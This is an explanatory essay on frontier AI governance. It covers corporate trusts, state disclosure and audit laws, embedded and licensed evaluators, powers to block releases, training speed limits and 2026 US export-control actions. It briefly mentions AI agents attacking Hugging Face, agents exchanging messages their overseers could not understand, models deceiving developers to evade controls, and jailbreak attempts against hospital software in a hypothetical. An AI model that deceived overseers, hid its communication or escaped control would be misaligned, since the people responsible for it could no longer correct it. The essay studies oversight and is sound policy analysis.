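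The trust also needs to fill its board seats to have a majority. In early October 2026, one of its four seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break most ties.

Anthropic's stockholders may be able to overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this possibility before the listing and criticized the lack of clear details. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust by voting. OpenAI's staff and investors had no such formal right in 2023, but they still reversed a board decision. So far there has been no public conflict of this kind at Anthropic.

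The founders' special share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors then divide into three groups with overlapping three-year terms, so nobody can replace the whole board at one election. The trust continues to choose the majority of directors.

Anthropic's future would then depend mainly on the trustees, who elect their own successors. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They could hire technical advisers, and they have no financial stake in a release. Still, Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." It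 means relying on people the founders helped to choose, and later on successors not yet chosen, rather than on the founders themselves.

People appointed to protect a company's mission can also make things worse. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fortune reported that legal scholars now use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that such guardians will harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. For example, Anthropic's trustees might block a release that would help defenders, while a less careful rival sells a similar model to everyone.

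### Should Amodei set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf argued that the public should not leave the pace of AI development to Amodei, even though Karpf believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, and Karpf thought Amodei's concern about AI clearly came second to his commercial ambitions. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf wrote. Karpf also thought that all of Amodei's proposals for slowing down would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

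Karpf was especially skeptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf pointed out that banks accept these supervisors because the law requires it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earned $80,000 for similar work alongside its staff would eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers paid evaluators salaries comparable to those of its staff, the evaluators would have a different reason not to upset the company. Karpf compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

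Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, which should reduce the temptation to put profit first. But each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the fifth each keeps would still be worth about $4 billion at the offering price.

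Anthropic delayed training soon after the listing, which counts somewhat against Karpf's view that commerce comes first, although the company had already collected the investors' money. Anthropic also removed its promise to pause, citing competition as one reason, and that fits Karpf's prediction better.

Amodei could be sincere and still take Anthropic public. If he believes that a careful company must stay near the frontier to influence the others, he needs a lot of money to keep Anthropic there. He also wants legislation on evaluators and pacing, so he and Karpf agree that voluntary measures are not enough. They disagree mainly about how far Anthropic should shape the rules. Karpf's warning about evaluators would apply to any company that could choose, pay and dismiss them, however honest its chief executive.

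### What can outlast a leader

A new chief executive who wants to release a dangerous model still has to work with the existing staff and customers. Engineers may refuse to skip the usual tests, and a hospital group may threaten to cancel its contract. Suppose such resistance stops three out of four careless leaders from releasing the model. Each company's yearly risk then falls from 3 percent to 0.75 percent, and the ten-year risk for five companies falls from 78 percent to a still substantial 31 percent.

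Some evidence suggests that a safety culture can recover from losses. In September 2026, more than two years after Leike's complaint, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised concerns. However, Altman was in charge both times. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has replaced its chief executive for more than a few days since it began selling AI models, so nobody knows how well either company's culture would survive a new one.

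Staff and customers can also push for a release. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their influence to bring back a chief executive the board no longer trusted. Kreps suggests that competition from Chinese models that answer almost any question could lead American companies to reconsider their safeguards.

Later leaders may also be more careful than today's, especially after an accident. Suppose that each year a careful company still has a 3 percent chance of becoming careless, but a careless one has a 20 percent chance of becoming careful again. In the long run, each company would be careless about 13 percent of the time, but at least one of five independent companies would be careless about half the time. A careful successor could tighten the safeguards or take a model off the market, but couldn't recall weights that someone had already published. Governments change leaders too, so a rule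 that depends on one official's goodwill has a similar weakness.

A new developer has no established culture or long-standing customers to restrain its first chief executive. It may still be careful. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later it held back Mythos. But the founders of the next company might leave their employer because they find it too cautious.

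## What government rules can require before a release

Unlike a voluntary promise or a careful board, a law applies to whoever is running a company at the time, including the founders of companies that don't exist yet. But the state laws passed so far mostly make companies describe their risks, and few rules anywhere would let a government stop a dangerous model before its release. Most proposals for that power date from 2026.

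### Disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes frontier developers tell outsiders some of what they know. It covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. A company that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
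- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model;
- regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

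New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same revenue threshold. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), companies must report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. If a company learned on a Monday that a model had escaped its control and injured someone, it would have to tell New York by Thursday, but California might not hear until the Tuesday two weeks later.

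These fines are too small to change a release decision by themselves. In our main example, the company stood to gain $8 billion from a release, 8,000 times the maximum fine. Disclosure has more effect through customers, investors and courts, because it makes a broken promise easier to notice. When outsiders had a 1 in 4 chance of noticing, getting caught had to cost the company more than $12 billion to change its decision. If disclosure raised the chance to 3 in 4, just over $4 billion would be enough.

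Disclosure therefore helps outsiders learn what a company has built, but it does little to stop a company that openly accepts a large risk. Neither state sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer whose framework promised very little could follow it fully and still release whatever it liked.

Rules also differ in what they count as an incident. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for national rules, lists four kinds of critical safety incident: theft or malicious alteration of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. California's list is similar but leaves out thefts of weights that don't injure anyone.

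The attack on Hugging Face might fall outside both lists. As Amodei noted, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in the specified way, and its lawyers could have disputed that past the 15-day deadline. A better definition would include any unauthorized attack on an outside system, even if it did little damage.

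Revenue thresholds leave another gap. They spare small businesses paperwork, but a new developer with few customers can have a very dangerous model. Anthropic's framework would cover a company whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train if it earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich start-up with no revenue, but not one that copied the leaders' methods for $300 million.

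Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois before it asked for stronger ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have required pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He argued that disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

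### Audits

A company writes its own disclosures, so someone else needs to check them. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

An annual audit comes too late to guide most release decisions. OpenAI put Astra into general release 27 days after its first warning about the model, so an auditor who visited every January would have examined that decision months after customers started using Astra. Annual audits are better suited to checking whether a company's safety process works, including whether it ran the tests it promised and whether anyone read the results.

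The value of an audit also depends heavily on what the auditor has to check. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the policy positions of five large developers. Google proposed annual audits by established audit firms, which would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process. Such an audit would catch a developer that skipped a promised test but would pass one that had never promised the test. This is a serious limitation because SaferAI gave the typical framework a score of 18 percent.

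Anthropic's framework would have an independent evaluator judge the risk itself. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the evaluator would see the unredacted version, test the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The developer couldn't block criticism, but it could keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details confidential.

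Customers could use a bad review to choose another supplier, and victims could use it in court, but a review doesn't prevent a release unless the law attaches a consequence to it. A company that expected to lose $5 billion from a disaster and earn $8 billion from a release might agree with the criticism and release the model anyway.

### Duties to reduce risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

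These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations of a model. A developer that refuses to cooperate or breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

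This is the first of these penalties that could affect a large company's decision. A developer with $60 billion in revenue would face a fine of up to $1.8 billion. In our main example, that isn't enough, because the penalty has to be more than $3 billion to outweigh the company's expected profit. A 3 percent fine would outweigh that profit only if the company had more than $100 billion in revenue and were certain to be caught.

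The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and can fine one that refuses. These powers come close to letting it block a release, but a developer doesn't need its approval beforehand, so the Commission would usually be acting after people had begun to use the model. It could still have a chatbot taken off a website, but it couldn't retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

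A duty to reduce risk addresses the externality directly because it requires the developer to protect strangers even when doing so is unprofitable. Deciding how much protection is enough is harder. The code of practice that accompanies the Act asks each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's supervision. An optimistic company can therefore propose a standard that its model already meets, and officials need enough expertise to challenge a standard that is too low.

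### Putting evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would be present during training, with access like an employee's, so they would not have to rely on the company's records as an auditor who arrives later does. In Amodei's September proposal, they would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

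Amodei's November principles would require every frontier developer to give evaluators this access. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, his reason is that people will otherwise struggle to believe the companies' own accounts of how safe they are. A company that has invited its evaluators can also ask them to leave when they become inconvenient, but under a law it would have to explain their dismissal to a regulator.

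An outside evaluator might have helped at OpenAI in May 2026, when a team failed to understand the messages that the company's agents were exchanging. An evaluator whose only job was to look for danger might have asked more questions, and could have taken them to someone who wasn't responsible for the schedule. But the evaluator might have been as puzzled as the team, and access helps only if the evaluator can recognize a problem.

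Evaluators could also help rivals slow down together, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, if the law required evaluators to report a forbidden training run to a regulator or the other companies.

Karpf's warning about evaluators who hope for a job at the company they evaluate applies here too. Anthropic's framework suggests a cooling-off period, during which former evaluators couldn't work for a developer they had assessed. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund so that no single company controls their income.

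### Licensed private verifiers

A government may not have enough experts to examine every frontier model. It could instead specify the safety results it wants and license private organizations to check whether companies achieve them. Gillian Hadfield, who studied companies' incentives with Askell, calls this approach "regulatory markets." Its supporters argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition would lead them to improve their methods.

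AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how far the idea had spread by 2026:

| Place | Plan | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Connecticut | The state may approve up to five verifiers, and their certificates would help a company in court | A pilot lasting several years, enacted in 2026 |
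| California | SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits | Failed in 2026 |
| Virginia | A state commission will study the idea | Study ordered |

The FRONTIER Act is the strictest of these plans because it would require large developers to take part. Connecticut instead rewards certified developers with some help in a future lawsuit, so a developer that refuses certification loses only that help. SB 813 offered a bigger reward, but a victim of a certified model might have been unable to sue even if the verifier had made a mistake. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from liability.

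AI Frontiers objects that under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay the organizations that certify them. A verifier that often refused certification could lose customers to one that usually granted it, so it might lower its standards even if no one offered a bribe.

If companies could shop around for a verifier, a dangerous model would be more likely to pass, even if every verifier were honest. Suppose five verifiers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. The model has a 10 percent chance of passing if the government assigns one verifier at random, but about a 41 percent chance if the company can approach all five and keep the best result.

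Anthropic's framework calls this danger "evaluator shopping." It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Evaluators would then have much less incentive to please the companies they evaluate, especially if companies also paid into a common fund. Random assignment would remove some of the competition that supporters of private verifiers value, but verifiers could still compete for better ratings.

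AI Frontiers proposes solving this problem with compulsory insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous model too easily would lose its own money, so it would have a reason to be strict. This should work for accidents that an insurer can afford, but it gives much less protection against a $2 trillion disaster. The largest policies cover around $10 billion, so the insurer, like the developer, would bear only part of the loss.

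### An industry standards body

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. FINRA can fine brokers who break its rules or expel them from the business.

Google has a similar plan for a Federal AI Regulation Organization, or FARO, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a "significantly more capable" model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues point out that Google presents this as certification and does not propose giving the government discretion to block a release.

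A common standard would ease competitive pressure, because a company that did the required safety work would know its rivals had to do it too. An industry-funded body could also pay the salaries AI experts expect, which a government agency often can't. The weakness is that the developer certifies itself. If Google believed its model was safe and FARO's staff disagreed, the plan would protect the public only if FARO could reject the certificate and punish a release without one.

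FINRA has that kind of leverage because brokers need its membership to do business. An AI standards body would need a similar source of leverage, such as a law that let only members in good standing release frontier models. The body could then block releases in practice, even if its founders didn't describe it as having that power.

### Government testers

OpenAI prefers to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. OpenAI's policy agenda doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. Without that power, CAISI could find that a model helps people make biological weapons and be unable to stop the company from releasing it.

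CAISI would also need to prepare for the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the obligations listed in OpenAI's blueprint form a sequence, in which some steps depend on others that the blueprint doesn't mention. For example, a law can't sensibly require every developer to pass a severe-risk test until someone has designed a reliable one and trained people to run it.

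Meta suggests giving the government technical staff and partly trained models during training, which could warn officials of a danger earlier than a test at the end would. But Meta rejects making review a condition of release, so its plan would not give the government a way to stop the danger. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month.

### The power to block a release

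In June 2026 Amodei proposed treating frontier models like airplanes. The Federal Aviation Administration has to approve a new design before an airline can fly passengers in it, and it can ground a plane that turns out to be dangerous. Under his proposal, a frontier model would have to pass outside tests for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

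This power deals with competition more directly than any of the weaker rules. In the earlier example of two companies that each had a dangerous model, a company that held back while the other released lost $11 billion, and if both released, each lost $9 billion. A regulator that refused both models would leave each company at zero, which is what they would have chosen if they had trusted each other.

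It also adds a check that doesn't depend on who runs the company. In an earlier example, ten companies each had a 95 percent chance of holding back a dangerous model, so the chance that all ten would do so was about 60 percent. If a regulator also catches 95 percent of the dangerous models that companies try to release, each model has only a 0.25 percent chance of getting out, and the chance of holding back all ten rises to about 97.5 percent.

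That calculation assumes the regulator and the companies make independent mistakes. If the regulator reads only the company's own test results, it will often miss what the company missed, and the second check adds much less. The power to block a release is therefore most valuable when the regulator has its own source of evidence.

Anthropic's framework sets out when an agency could act. It would need to find one of four violations:

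- The company hadn't completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was biased or unqualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could prevent arbitrary decisions by limiting the agency to these four grounds, making it treat equally capable models alike, and giving companies a fast appeal. They could also require the agency to go to court before imposing any remedy. Such limits would be a considerable change from June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models over security concerns that the Council on Foreign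 Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined".

The same limits could let a dangerous model through. If an agency may not rely on its own view of the risk, it can't block a model that a well-qualified evaluator has wrongly passed. If it must always win a lawsuit before blocking a release, a company can release the model while the lawyers are still preparing. To address the delay, Anthropic proposes a temporary order for imminent dangers, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The problem of a mistaken evaluator has no equally simple solution. Someone must make the final decision, so lawmakers have to decide whether a regulator's errors or an evaluator's worry them more.

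### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

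The word "imminent" could exclude some of the worst dangers. A criminal might need a year to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon, and nobody could predict who would do it or when. The model would still be dangerous on the day of its release, but a company could reasonably argue that no disaster was imminent.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company eventually wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, and pointed out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable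 and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for, even if it would like more.

Mowshowitz's position in that argument is stronger, because legislators tend to treat a company's own proposal as the most it will accept without opposition. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

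### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed in November

In his November 30 essay, Amodei asks for considerably more. Stanton (2026) lists the essay's five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally. They would undergo mandatory outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The law would limit how fast AI could improve itself and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

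The June framework was mostly about deployed models, though its risk reports covered some internal use. The largest change came in November, when Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use too, through "a well-defined administrative process." This makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which came from models OpenAI hadn't released. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for making the rules compulsory: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

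He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He thinks a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," Lotz reports. The October draft would have overridden some state AI laws, so this is another point on which he asks for more in the November essay.

A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each new capability threshold. This is close to Amodei's fifth principle, under which the government would block models that reached certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety.

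OpenAI also recommends monitoring a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A regulator could check perplexity during training, and it might reveal progress that a FLOP count would miss, such as gains from a better training method that used the same amount of computing. But danger doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to how well a model predicts text, so a regulator would still have to test whether the model could attack a hospital.

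Just Security's article on Mythos favors giving the government power to pause a release. A pause is easier to justify than a ban when the danger is uncertain, because it gives testers time to assess it. A pause also has to end, and the regulator would need to say beforehand what evidence would end it. Otherwise the company could wait for the deadline, or the government could keep renewing the pause without ever justifying a refusal to allow the release.

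The companies' positions are further apart than their shared calls for regulation suggest:

| Proposal | Could the government stop a release? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Yes | When a regulator refuses a license to deploy the model |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | When required reports or evaluations are missing or inadequate, or when they show a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Yes, in a few cases | When disaster is imminent and large enough |
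| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes, and it could stop training or internal use too | When the risk to the public is unacceptable |
| Google's FARO plan | Google proposes certification instead | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's policy agenda | The agenda doesn't address this | Not applicable |
| Meta | No | Not applicable |

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Frontier developers already use their models to help build better ones. If AI eventually did all of this work without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, the process could move faster than anyone could check it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

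Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. Anthropic voluntarily waits only 14 days. Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during its 14-day wait, so the wait should give safety researchers a small head start.

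The faster AI research becomes, the more a required wait before a model can be used slows it down. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build each new generation of models, counting from the day it can use the previous one. A 90-day wait makes each cycle 50 percent longer. If AI later cuts the work to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. A 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, however fast its research became, while a 14-day wait would limit it to about 26.

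The rule would be harder to enforce than this arithmetic suggests, because a company might make many small improvements and claim that none was significant. If the rule covered only models at least 10 percent more capable than the last, five successive improvements of 9 percent would each be exempt, though together they would make a model about 54 percent more capable. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

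Evaluators would also have to know what staff were using a model for. An engineer who asks it to repair a data-processing tool may be helping to train its successor, and a model that finds security flaws in the training system is doing both security work and AI development. A waiting period would therefore be much easier to enforce with evaluators inside the company than with an inspector who visited once a year.

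### One model's path through the rules

Suppose the United States adopted Anthropic's June framework, added Amodei's November principles, and set the wait at 75 days. Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, earned $2 billion from AI last year and plans to train a model called Heron with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rules would cover it.

In January, before training Heron, Larkspur assesses the risks and predicts that the model will be much better at hacking than its last one. It promises stronger classifiers and better protection for the weights. Embedded evaluators check that the security work is finished before training starts.

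**In March, during training,** a test shows that Heron has reached the regulator's cybersecurity threshold earlier than Larkspur expected. The regulator could stop the training, but it lets Larkspur continue after the evaluators confirm that the company has moved Heron to computers without internet access.

Training ends on April 20, and Larkspur completes another risk assessment before its staff begin using Heron. They can ask the model to look for flaws in the company's systems, but they can't use it to design its successor until July 4.

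In May, the regulator randomly assigns a licensed outside evaluator to test Heron. The evaluator makes 200 attempts to get past Heron's safeguards, and 30 of those attempts produce a working attack on hospital software. It concludes that Heron poses a significant risk of catastrophe and publishes this conclusion without the details that would help an attacker.

Larkspur planned to release Heron on June 10. On June 1, the regulator forbids the release and tells the company it can apply again when its safeguards improve.

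In June, Larkspur appeals the refusal and asks a court for a fast review. It argues that the evaluator tested an old classifier and that the regulator approved an equally capable rival in March. The judge has to decide only whether the regulator followed the rules and the evidence, not whether Heron is safe. According to the records, just 1 of 200 attempts succeeded against the rival, so the two companies' safeguards weren't equal. The judge upholds the refusal but orders that the new classifier be tested promptly.

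In the second test, 2 of 200 attempts succeed. On July 24, the regulator allows general access and Larkspur starts selling Heron, about six weeks late.

A profit-seeking company would dislike the six-week delay, but it wouldn't have to fear that a less careful competitor would sell an unsafe model in the meantime. The outcome depends heavily on the quality of the tests. If the evaluator had made only 10 attempts in May, there would have been about a 20 percent chance that none succeeded, and Heron might have gone on sale in June with its old classifier.

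The result would be different if Larkspur wanted to publish Heron's weights. Anyone who downloaded the model could remove its safeguards, so the evaluator would have to test it without them, and a better classifier wouldn't help. Larkspur might have to sell access through its own computers and keep the weights private.

The timing of each rule therefore matters as much as its strength:

| Step | Does it cover internal use? | Does it help with open weights? |
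|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training | Yes | Yes, if it considers what happens when users remove the safeguards |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, until publication |
| Incident reports | Yes | Only partly, because the developer can't see most private use |
| Waiting period before AI research | Yes | Only before publication, unless the rule also binds everyone who downloads the model |
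| Outside testing | Yes, if the law requires testing before internal use | Yes, if testers remove the safeguards |
| Public report on a new model | No, it begins at general release | It informs users but can't recall the model |
| Order forbidding a release | No, it needs a separate power over training and internal use | Yes, if it comes before publication |
| Order restricting a released model | No | Very little |

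These steps can also miss models released only to selected users. Anthropic's framework requires a detailed public report when a company releases a model for general access, but a model shared with 50 chosen partners might not need one. The company would still have to cover it in its next six-monthly risk report, but by then an intruder could have been using the model for months. An intruder reportedly gained access to Mythos within weeks. A rule that treated a release as starting when the first outside user gets access would close this gap.

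## What can go wrong with government oversight

A regulator that can block a release might stop a harmless model, let a dangerous one through or favor one company over another. Oversight works only if officials can foresee a disaster, have enough reason to prevent it and keep preventing it under later leaders. The self-interest argument requires the same of companies. Events in the United States since June 2026 give some evidence of how well officials would meet these conditions.

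### Washington's first attempt

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set out a plan for reviewing AI models. It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can hack and to design a voluntary review framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory license for new models.

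On June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

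The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials had described a jailbreak only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

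*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Anthropic's account and a conflicting one from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could help make a working cyberweapon. He also said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Outsiders still can't tell which account is more accurate.

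The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that the two sides had negotiated through private letters and published no standard for future cases.

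OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 while Fable was still unavailable. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices had asked the company to limit the launch, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected to stagger its release, but did not expect a limit of around 20 partners, each approved by the government. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but didn't want this process to become the "long-term default." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had allowed a broad launch.

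The White House said it finished its voluntary framework on August 1, but it didn't publish the document. A month later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government offices to find out what the framework contained, which companies had joined and what law it was based on (Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

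### Law, standards and appeals

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which it normally uses for goods such as advanced chips. Under that law, Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, privately telling it that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere.

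It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* went through the problem roughly as follows:

1. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country.
2. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer. They never see the weights or the code.
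3. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that merely potential access to technology isn't a release.
4. The government could answer that foreigners can use a model's answers to train a copy, so access is almost as good as having the technology.
5. But people can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, and the rule about foreigners inside the United States still exempts finished programs.

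The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but that rule doesn't seem to justify cutting off people such as a Canadian nurse working in Ohio.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and found the legal authority plausible. If a model's answer helps someone build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might count as controlled technology. On that reasoning, though, a ban on all foreign access makes sense only if the model's safeguards don't work, and whether they worked was in dispute. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

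No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The government could therefore send a similar letter again, and the recipient would know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

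| Government action | Legal basis | Published standard? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | Names no statute that would allow mandatory licensing | No, the test is classified | It creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court |
| June 12 letter to Anthropic | Export control law, on a disputed reading | No | A customer sued, but no court ruled |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | A request, which OpenAI accepted | No | There was no formal order to appeal |
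| August 1 framework | Not disclosed | No | Not disclosed |

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concluded that these steps together amount to a "de facto" licensing system, meaning one that exists in practice without a law behind it (*The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argued that OpenAI must have noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

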